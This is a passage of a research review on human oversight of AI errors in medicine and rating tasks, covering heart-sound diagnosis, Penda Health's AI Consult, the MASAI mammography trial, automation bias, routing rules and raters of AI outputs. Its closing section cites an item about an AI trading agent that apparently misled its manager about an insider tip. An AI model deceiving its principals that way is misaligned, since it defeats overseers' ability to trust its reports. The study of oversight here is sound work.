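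The paper calls all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Another 19 were resident physicians, who work under supervision, and 11 were more experienced. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, gives the accuracy figures correctly but describes the students, 38% of the sample, only as "still in training", which could suggest that they were already doctors. Adjusting for work experience did not change the results, but 11 experienced physicians are too few to show much about experts.

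### What the mismatched recordings change

Participants saw two visual displays of each heart sound as they listened. In the last block, the researchers paired the sounds with displays from different recordings, as an additional sign that the system was malfunctioning. A participant could therefore have answered wrongly by relying on the displays, without following the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two causes.

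Participants who decided first received the same mismatched sound and display before they saw the AI's answer, and their initial accuracy held up. The mismatch alone therefore probably does not explain why their final answers were worse. Final accuracy was also below unassisted accuracy in the second and third blocks, which had no mismatch, so the finding that a poor AI makes people less accurate than they are without it does not depend on the last block.

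The comparison between the two orders is less certain. The overall pattern across blocks differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.037), but the published averages and spreads for the last block imply a difference of 12.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 27, which includes zero. The participants who decided first could also examine the mismatched material before and after the AI's answer, which may have added to their doubts. Every participant completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. The study gives good reason to doubt that deciding first protects people from a failing AI, but only weak evidence that it makes things worse.

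### Using disagreements to detect a failing AI

Deferring to the AI can be sensible in any single case. Suppose a physician classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly and makes errors independently of the AI. The table shows how often the two would disagree and how often the physician would be right when they did.

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements in 10 cases | Disagreements in which the physician is right |
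|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2.2 | 14% |
| 90% | 2.6 | 31% |
| 60% | 4.4 | 73% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 80% |
| 0% | 8.0 | 100% |

A physician who believes the AI is 96% accurate should usually defer to it when they disagree, because the AI would be right in about six of every seven disagreements. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, the physician should usually keep their own judgment. A single disagreement looks the same in both situations, but disagreements are more than twice as common when the AI is 50% accurate.

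Software could count how often clinicians and the AI disagree, across many clinicians, and alert the hospital when the count rises. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can monitor patterns across many cases, are better placed to detect malfunctions than physicians treating patients under time pressure. The count is more informative when clinicians decide before seeing the AI's answer, because people who have already seen it will often agree with it. A rise could also come from harder cases or less skilled staff, so someone would still have to investigate. The method works less well if the AI and the clinicians tend to make the same mistakes.

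Forcing may also have helped in the nutrition task because the errors there were easier to confirm. A missed ingredient is visible in the photograph once someone looks for it, while a faint heart murmur remains a matter of judgement. Someone who can point to evidence has a better reason to overrule the AI than someone who only has a different impression. Radiologists also have to judge ambiguous evidence, and wrong AI advice sways them too.

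Schlicker and colleagues note that deciding first may be worth keeping for another reason, because it could help preserve diagnostic skill.

### AI alerts in Nairobi clinics

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians enter their own decisions before an AI comments on them, and the AI often doesn't interrupt. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. They see the patient and enter their notes, test orders, diagnosis and treatment into the electronic record. Each time they finish one of these fields, a system called AI Consult sends the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice that the clinician can choose to open. Red shows a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can leave the decision unchanged.

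Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the AI check right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking it back. People may need to decide before they see the AI's view, but they also need to see it before they commit to that decision in front of someone else.

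*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult in 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave it to about half the clinicians in each clinic, 57 of 106 in total. The abstract gives 39,849 visits, but the numbers for the two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI.

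In the main study period, diagnostic errors were 16% less common in the AI group, and treatment errors were 13% less common. That is about 5.5 fewer diagnostic errors and 7.2 fewer treatment errors per 100 visits. These figures imply that about half the visits in the AI group still had a treatment error.

The time cost was noticeable. The median visit took 16.4 minutes of a clinician's time with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it.

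### How clinicians handled the alerts

Penda measured the share of visits that ended with at least one red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. The system also ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could tell which alerts they would have received. At first, the rate was about 35 to 40% in both groups. Clinicians with the AI often missed the alerts or left their decisions unchanged.

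Penda then actively promoted the system. Respected colleagues in each clinic showed others how to use it, managers coached clinicians who left many alerts unresolved, and each clinician learned how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. But the clinicians with the highest rates did not improve, and were getting worse towards the end.

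In the month before this campaign, diagnostic errors were only 6.4% less common in the AI group and treatment errors 4.3% less common, and both differences could be due to chance. The larger effects afterwards suggest that the campaign helped. But Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted the alerts during that first month. No group received the improved software without the campaign, so the study cannot show how much each contributed.

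Clinicians also began to avoid problems before the AI raised them. In the AI group, the share of visits in which the AI's first response was red in at least one category fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45 to 50% in the other group. The drop may reflect better medicine, better notes or both. Clinicians with the AI wrote longer notes, and the physicians who judged the visits saw only the written record. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

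In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

A later randomised trial at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), made patient outcomes its main measure. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. The trial gives stronger evidence against a large benefit or harm to patients than against a small one.

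### Did clinicians catch the AI's errors?

AI Consult is meant to catch clinicians' errors. In a report by Michigan Public (2026), a clinician named Njeri credits it with catching a condition in a child who "would have just gone home". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors measure this kind of benefit.

The AI can raise a false alarm that leads a clinician to change a correct plan, or show green when the plan is wrong. Korom and colleagues did not measure how often clinicians noticed either kind of error.

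The AI in this study missed many errors. Physicians found an error in 20.5% of cases where the AI's last response on the diagnosis was green, and in 33.6% of cases where its last response on the treatment was green. Nobody had corrected these errors by the end of the visit. Physicians also found no clinically meaningful error in about 54% of the diagnoses left in red. Some of those alerts were probably false alarms that clinicians had rightly dismissed, although the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error.

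The left-in-red rate counts every dismissed alert as a failure, even when the alert was wrong. A clinician who followed every alert would score very well but catch none of the wrong ones. Most alerts seem to have been sound, so pressure to follow them may have helped patients overall, but it may also have made clinicians less likely to reject a wrong one. Penda's safety reports contain no case in which the AI's advice created a new risk, but they include only problems that someone noticed and reported.

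*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring a catch rate. It studied an earlier version of AI Consult that gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits and judged that the AI had given potentially harmful advice in 115. Clinicians fully adopted the advice in 25 of these cases, partly adopted it in 42 and did not act on it in 48. If only the last group counts as catches, the catch rate is 42%.

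That figure may not measure vigilance. Clinicians changed nothing after consulting the AI in 62% of all visits, so some may have avoided its bad advice by ignoring it. A clinician who never read the AI's responses would have a catch rate of 100% by this method. The figure could also be too low, because in many of the most serious cases the AI had endorsed a mistake that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who kept that plan had failed to correct the mistake, but the AI had not caused it.

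The same problem affects the paper's warning that clinicians followed 58% of harmful advice but only 22% of beneficial advice. Clinicians had to change the notes to follow beneficial advice, but they sometimes counted as following harmful advice when they had changed nothing.

In the later randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts, assessing both the AI's advice and the clinician's response. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in about 92% of alerts, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. They rated the advice neutral or worse in only 82 alerts, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to sound advice. In this trial, which offered clinicians no incentives to use the AI,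 they failed to use good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice.

Tracing alerts this way is a good way to measure a catch rate, but 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts are too few for a precise estimate. The margin of error could be up to 15 percentage points. A sample of red alerts also leaves out every case where the AI wrongly showed green.

### Health workers who revised their own plans

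*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether people who decide first can tell good advice from bad. In two Nigerian clinics, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a plan for each. They then received an AI's feedback and could revise the plan. In training, they had been warned that the feedback might be flawed and told to adopt only advice they agreed with. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated each patient, so the researchers could compare the physician's plan with the health worker's plans from before and after the feedback.

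The AI made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers had an independent opinion and could see where the AI disagreed, but they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the recommendations that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

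The physician's plan is an imperfect standard because physicians make mistakes too, so the researchers also tested patients for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia. After the AI's feedback, the health workers' plans included fewer malaria tests that would have been negative but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. The revised plans would not have detected significantly more cases of any of the three.

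The study also raises doubts about judging such systems from written records, as all three Penda studies did at least in part. Academic physicians who read only the notes rated the AI-assisted plans more highly, but physicians who had examined the patients, and did not know which plans were AI-assisted, saw little or no improvement. Abaluck and colleagues note that reviewers who rely on a record cannot account for what the health worker missed or left out. The AI has the same limitation because it can check a plan only against the symptoms someone wrote down.

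## Breast screening in which AI decides how many radiologists look

In the Kenyan and Nigerian clinics, a health worker examined every patient regardless of what the AI did. Breast screening programmes can use AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. European guidelines recommend two, because a second reader finds some cancers that the first misses. But most mammograms are normal and many countries are short of radiologists, so an AI that could identify the mammograms for which a second reader adds little would save a lot of work.

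### How the trial divided the reading

Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

1. A radiographer takes two images of each breast. Software then randomly assigns the examination to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI.
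2. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gives the examination a cancer risk score from 1 to 10.
3. Examinations that score 1 to 9 go to one radiologist. Those that score 10 go to two, and the second sees the first one's assessment.
4. The radiologist knows the score from the start. If it is 8 or more, they read the images once without help and then again with the AI's marks on suspicious areas. Lower scores come with no marks.
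5. The radiologist either clears the woman or recalls her for further tests, and can refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, the instruction is to recall her unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

The AI therefore replaces the second reader on most examinations and assists the remaining readers. It never clears or recalls anyone by itself. An early analysis of about 80,000 women shows how the work and the cancers were distributed within the AI group.

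| AI's risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | AI marks | Cancers found | Examinations read per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 208 | 14 |

The AI failed to score another 306 examinations, which went to standard reading.

Radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 women in the AI's highest-risk group, so they did not follow its strongest warnings mechanically. Of the women recalled, 136 had cancer. The early analysis could not show whether radiologists were right to clear the other 301, because a missed cancer might take up to two years to appear.

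### More cancers found with fewer readings

The full trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and excluded 19 from the analysis. The detection figures below come from the trial's 2025 publication, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). The other figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

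| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44.2% fewer readings. About 1.5% of women without cancer in each group had a false alarm.

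The MASAI trial narrowly met its success criterion for interval cancers, but it did not show that AI-supported reading prevents them. Its registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), defined success as an interval cancer rate no more than 20% higher than with standard reading. The estimated rate was 12% lower (82 cancers compared with 93), with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as a reduction, but the researchers said that the study was too small to show superiority, as Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*.

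Sensitivity rose mostly because screening found more cancers, an extra 1.4 per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have appeared before the next screening. The AI may have found these cancers a round early, which could help the women, or the cancers may never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor such overdiagnosis.

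Removing the second reader probably led to few missed cancers. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, roughly 9% more than one reader would find. At that rate, a second reader would have added about three cancers to the 36 found among examinations with one reader. In the same early analysis, screening detected 41 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group.

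The programme chose how much work to save when it set the threshold for a second reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, makes the same point about AI screening in general. If examinations scoring 8 or 9 had also gone to two radiologists, the saving would have fallen from about 44% to 37%. Two radiologists would then have looked at all but six of the cancers that the AI group's radiologists found.

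### When the AI scores a cancer as low risk

Suppose the AI gives a score of 3 to an examination that contains a cancer. One radiologist looks at it, knowing that the AI rated the risk as low and seeing no AI marks on the images. If the radiologist clears the woman, the woman may not learn of the cancer until she finds a lump or attends her next screening.

People caught the AI's errors on the six cancers found among low-scoring examinations. The radiologists may not have spotted all six on the images, since about a quarter of the recalls from single-reader examinations followed a symptom the woman had reported.

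The interval cancer rate does not show how many such errors nobody caught, because it combines cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed, cancers that the AI flagged but radiologists dismissed, and cancers that were not yet visible.

*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) allows a rough estimate. It examined 46 interval cancers from screening with a three-dimensional form of mammography. The AI had given 19 of them (41%) a score of 7 or less. Radiologists looked back at those 19 and saw no sign of cancer in 12 and at least a faint sign in seven.

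At the trial's final rate, the 39,996 women in the AI group of the early analysis would have had about 62 interval cancers. If 41% had low scores, about 26 cancers would have been low-scoring, and about nine of those would have been visible in hindsight. With six low-scoring cancers caught, the radiologists' catch rate would be 6/(6 + 26), or 19%, counting every miss, and 6/(6 + 9), or 40%, counting only the visible ones. These figures mix two imaging methods and rely on very few cancers, so the true rate could be quite different. But they show that a programme can find 29% more cancers even if its radiologists miss most of those that the AI scores as low risk.

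Lång and colleagues deliberately told radiologists the score "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected a low score to make radiologists less willing to recall a woman, which would reduce false alarms, and a high score to make them more willing, which would reduce missed cancers. This makes sense for the programme as a whole, since almost every alarm in the low-risk group is false, but it also makes radiologists less likely to catch the few cancers the AI has missed.

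Lång and colleagues concluded from the unchanged false-positive rate that the AI had not caused harmful automation bias. This is evidence against radiologists following the AI's false alarms, but the false-positive rate does not measure errors of omission, which appear as missed cancers. The researchers also warned that over-reliance could grow over time.

A better test was under way in early 2026. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, that the team was running the same AI on the examinations of the women whose radiologists had worked without it. The team can then compare how often one radiologist who knows the AI's score finds low-scoring cancers with how often two radiologists who don't know it find them. The team was also reviewing the interval cancers to see which ones had been visible at screening.

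### Radiologists who receive wrong suggestions

Experiments can measure a catch rate more directly. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

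| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The catch rate, shown in the last column, more than doubled with experience, but even the most experienced group corrected fewer than half the errors. When the suggestion was right, all three groups replaced it with a wrong rating about a fifth of the time.

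Every radiologist saw suggestions throughout, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 12 mammograms they would have rated correctly on their own. It also counted a rating as correct only if it matched the exact category, and a rating that is one category off does not always change the patient's care. The table therefore probably overstates how much harm wrong suggestions would do in a clinic.

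*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that includes the missing comparison. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed a cancer in 14 and marked a normal image in another 14.

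On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Seeing the cases a second time should have helped them, so the order of the readings is unlikely to explain the fall. Students in the flight simulator experiment similarly overlooked events that their computer aid did not flag, but these readers were experienced professionals doing their own job.

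Readers did better on the normal images that the AI wrongly marked, correctly clearing a median of 39% with AI and 21% without. This may reflect healthy scepticism, or low suspicion scores, which the AI displays beside each mark, may have reassured them. In one example described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI's marks on a normal image had scores of only 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm on that image without AI, and only two did so with it.

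Eye tracking suggests how the misses happened. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, readers fixed their gaze on slightly fewer points per second (0.44 compared with 0.47). In an earlier study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using AI were more accurate overall and spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This focus makes the search efficient when the AI marks the right place, but may leave it incomplete when the AI marks the wrong place or nothing.

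Experience may protect people more from false alarms than from omissions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for weak spots in brain arteries. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. The most experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without AI. But each group read only 30 scans per condition.

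All these experiments are small and contain far more AI errors than a screening programme would. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the study by Taib and colleagues, and the readers had little previous experience with AI. With more experience, they might have learned to distrust the AI when it flagged nothing, or come to rely on it more. In the trial, radiologists also read high-scoring images once before seeing the AI's marks, so they partly decided first, but they already knew the score.

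### Why people miss rare targets

Radiologists reading low-scoring examinations may also miss a larger share of cancers because cancers are rare in those examinations, as the data labellers did with rare targets. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

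Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe tested this in breast screening in 2013. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a hospital's radiologists. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

The main cause seems to be that people change their threshold for raising an alarm, rather than become worse at telling targets from normal images. This may explain why a 2003 study by David Gur and colleagues found no significant prevalence effect when radiologists read chest X-rays. The study measured how well readers separated abnormal images from normal ones across all possible thresholds, so it would not have detected a change in threshold alone.

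Cancer is much rarer among the examinations that AI scores as low-risk. Radiologists found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women in standard reading, compared with 0.2 per 1,000 among the trial's low-scoring examinations. Most of the trial's radiologists normally read at least 5,000 examinations a year. A radiologist who read 5,000 low-scoring examinations would find about one cancer.

A better AI can make this worse. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, a newer version of the AI used in the trial gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. This halved the share with lower scores. The share of interval cancers with the top score stayed at about 45%, so the update helped mainly with cancers that radiologists were already finding.

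### Planting known errors in the work

Airport security has the same problem, because screeners almost never see a real bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who raise the alarm see a message that the threat was artificial, and those who don't are shown what they missed. This gives screeners practice with immediate feedback and lets managers measure each screener's detection rate.

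Evans and colleagues' experiment shows that planting test cases is possible in breast screening too. To measure how well radiologists catch the AI's errors, a programme would need to plant cancers that the AI had scored as low risk and show that score, because an obvious cancer with a made-up low score would be too easy to catch. Old interval cancers with a visible sign are a natural source, since both the AI and the radiologists missed them the first time.

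Planting 100 such cases among the trial's 30,464 low-scoring examinations would add only 0.3% to the reading. If radiologists caught 40 of them, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. That is precise enough to judge the programme but not individual radiologists, since each of the 16 would see only about six planted cases. Cancers would still be rare, at about 3.5 per 1,000 examinations, but more common than before, so the result might slightly overstate the radiologists' usual detection rate.

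Planting cases is a less attractive remedy here. Raising cancers to 10% of the low-scoring examinations would take about 3,400 planted cases, or 11% more reading. If planting works by making radiologists more willing to recall women, it will also produce more false alarms. Each extra percentage point in the recall rate would mean about 305 more women recalled from this group. Even if a one-point increase caught all nine visible cancers in the rough estimate above, it would mean 34 extra recalls for each extra cancer found, compared with about four recalls per cancer in standard reading.

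Practice outside the daily work may need fewer planted cases. In experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a better threshold when targets became rare again. Radiologists could practise on past AI errors in the same way. The extra false alarms would remain, so a programme would still have to decide how many to accept.

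That decision is easier in an accounts department. A clerk who wrongly questions an invoice wastes a few minutes, whereas a false alarm in breast screening frightens a patient and leads to a hospital appointment. If wrong payments are expensive, it could be worth planting errors to keep clerks alert as well as to measure their performance. The company can take these errors from its own past failures and include the AI's original recommendations.

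Radiologists often compare a mammogram with the same woman's earlier ones, so a planted case needs a believable history to pass as real. The programme also has to prevent a planted case from triggering a real recall letter.

Planted cases show how well reviewers catch the AI's errors, but not how often the AI makes them. In an editorial quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local images, because an update to the AI or the X-ray machine can change the AI's accuracy without anyone noticing. A programme needs both tests to estimate how many of the AI's errors go uncaught. It also has to renew the planted cases after an AI update, because the new version may miss different cancers.

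## Fact-checkers and raters who share items with an AI

The Swedish screening programme used an AI's score to decide whether one or two radiologists read each examination, so a person still looked at every one. A routing rule can go further and let the AI handle some items alone. This saves more work and can also reduce errors if people do better than the AI on the items they still handle. Two studies from 2026 tested routing with people recruited online. Routing improved accuracy in one study and produced almost no gain in the other.

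### Fact-checking with the AI's probability on the screen

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues describe an experiment in which American adults judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. About 65% of the statements were true. The screen showed an AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true and a link to a Google search. Participants saw the right answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and had a chance of winning $20 more.

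The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024, and it had no web access. The researchers first calibrated its estimates of how likely each statement was to be true, so that about 70% of the statements it rated at 70% were true. The calibrated ratings show how often the AI would be right by itself. For example, answering "true" at a rating of 70% is right about 70% of the time, and answering "false" at a rating of 20% is right about 80% of the time.

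In the first stage, 1,501 participants judged 30 statements each. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%). People beat the AI only when its probability estimate was between 33% and 69%. When the estimate was 50%, no better than a guess, people were right 62% of the time. When it was about 81%, they were right 79% of the time and would have done slightly better by following the AI.

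People gave the AI's confident estimates too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own knowledge. Of the statements that participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. In a statistical model of their decisions, removing this overconfidence raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing their distrust of the AI raised it by only 0.1. In an earlier study that Agarwal also led, by contrast, radiologists judged their own ability well but distrusted the AI. Training that helps one workforce may therefore not help another.

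Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement rated at 100% than on one rated at 50%. But this barely reduced the quality of their own judgement, so there was no reason to make the AI vaguer to keep them alert, although there can be in the effort model of recruiters.

### How the sufficient-statistic method chooses a rule

An organisation could try out routing rules on its staff one by one, but the number of possible rules is endless. Agarwal and colleagues show that, under one assumption, a single curve is enough to choose the best rule. They call the curve V(x). It gives the share of items people get right when they see that the AI puts the probability of "true" at x. Economists call such a summary a sufficient statistic, because the designer needs to know nothing else about how people behave. The method has four steps:

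1. Calibrate the AI's scores on items with known answers.
2. Show people the scores on a sample of items and record how often they are right at each score, which gives V(x).
3. Compare V(x) with the AI's own accuracy at that score, which is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Give the item to whichever does better, the person or the AI.
4. Multiply the accuracy at each score by how often that score occurs, and add up the results. This predicts the rule's overall accuracy before anyone uses it.

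The curve also predicts how accurate people will be when they see less information. If they know only that about 65% of all statements are true, their predicted accuracy is 67.3%, the height of the curve at 0.65.

In the second stage, Agarwal and colleagues tested five arrangements on new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
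|---|---|---|
| People judge everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People judge everything and see the AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People judge everything and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest and see its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |

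The last arrangement was the most accurate, as the method had predicted, by 2.6 points over having people judge everything with the AI's help and by 1.6 points over the AI alone. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Almost all the gain came from dividing the items between people and the AI, rather than from having them work on the same item. An organisation could hide the AI's estimate on the cases it sends to people, which would keep their judgements independent while losing almost no accuracy.

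The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Amin and colleagues point out that this assumption usually fails when the person and the AI draw on the same evidence. In the experiment, people's judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.13 to 0.20). The correlation would probably be much higher for a clerk and an AI that read the same purchase order, so a company should test the chosen rule on real work before relying on the prediction.

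### What routing does to the catch rate

Of 100 statements that the AI rated at 81%, it would get about 19 wrong. People who saw that rating got about 21 wrong, so they introduced about two more errors than they corrected. Automating these statements prevents the errors people introduce but also gives up the corrections they would have made, so fewer errors get out overall even though the catch rate on these statements falls to zero.

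Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which had web access and judged 86.4% of statements correctly. Under the best rule for dividing statements between people and the AI, 13.9% would go to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. The rule's advantage over the AI alone would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the remaining errors would be in statements that no person sees. Under the Sol rule, people would receive 14 of every 100 statements. They are right on about two thirds of these, so they would get four or five wrong. The rule produces about 13 errors per 100 statements in total, so the other eight or nine would be in statements that no person sees. That is about two thirds of the remaining errors, compared with about a third for GPT-4o by the same calculation.

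Sol is probably better than these figures suggest. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and blamed 12 on a wrong or ambiguous answer key. If that share is typical, Sol was actually wrong on about 5% of statements. Nobody in the experiment worked with Sol. People using Google and an AI with web access would read many of the same pages, which makes the assumption behind the prediction less likely to hold.

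### Raters who correct fewer of the AI's errors with its help

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of gain in tasks that resemble overseeing AI systems. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers chose tasks that a test model got right less than 70% of the time, so that people had room to contribute. Three people rated each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

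Overall accuracy hides the difference between two conditional accuracies, people's accuracy on the items the AI got wrong and their accuracy on the items it got right. The first resembles a catch rate, but the unassisted raters never saw the AI's answers. For them, it measures the share of the AI's errors that their answers would have corrected if someone had used them.

The study tested two forms of assistance. In the first, called Top-N, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet gave up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The screen showed the answers in random order and left out the model's confidence, to discourage raters from defaulting to the model's top answer.

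In the second, called iterative subtask delegation, Google's Gemini broke the question into smaller ones. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit, and left the others blank. It then either divided the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for raters to review.

The table compares each form of assistance with unassisted raters. The last row follows from the published figures.

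| | Unassisted, against Sonnet | Top-N (Sonnet) | Unassisted, against Gemini | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items the AI got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Items the AI got right | about 76% | about 84% | about 78% | about 89% |

With Top-N, overall accuracy hardly changed because raters' gains on items Sonnet got right almost offset their losses on items it got wrong. In 1,000 items, Sonnet would get 347 wrong. Unassisted raters would answer about 127 of those correctly, and assisted raters about 71. On the items Sonnet got right, assisted raters would give about 48 more correct answers than unassisted raters, but an organisation that already has Sonnet's answers does not need those.

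Subtask delegation raised overall accuracy by two points but removed about two fifths of the useful corrections. A manager who tracked only the raters' accuracy would have missed that loss.

Offering raters alternative answers did little to protect them from the model's mistakes. When the model's top answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in the deception task and 16% in the task about users' preferences. Subtask delegation was meant to let people focus on the uncertain parts, but on questions about culture the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, and raters mostly reviewed its work.

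In one deception item, an AI trading agent told its manager that it had considered an insider tip. The answer key labeled the message as not deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed. All three Top-N raters called it deceptive, although they were less confident than the unassisted raters.

These comparisons cannot prove that the assistance caused the change. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned raters at random. Some groups were also small, with only 11 unassisted raters on the robot task. The unassisted figures depended heavily on data cleaning. At one stage, faulty software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers to the culture questions but almost none from raters who worked with subtasks. This imbalance produced most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on those questions until the team found and corrected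 the error.

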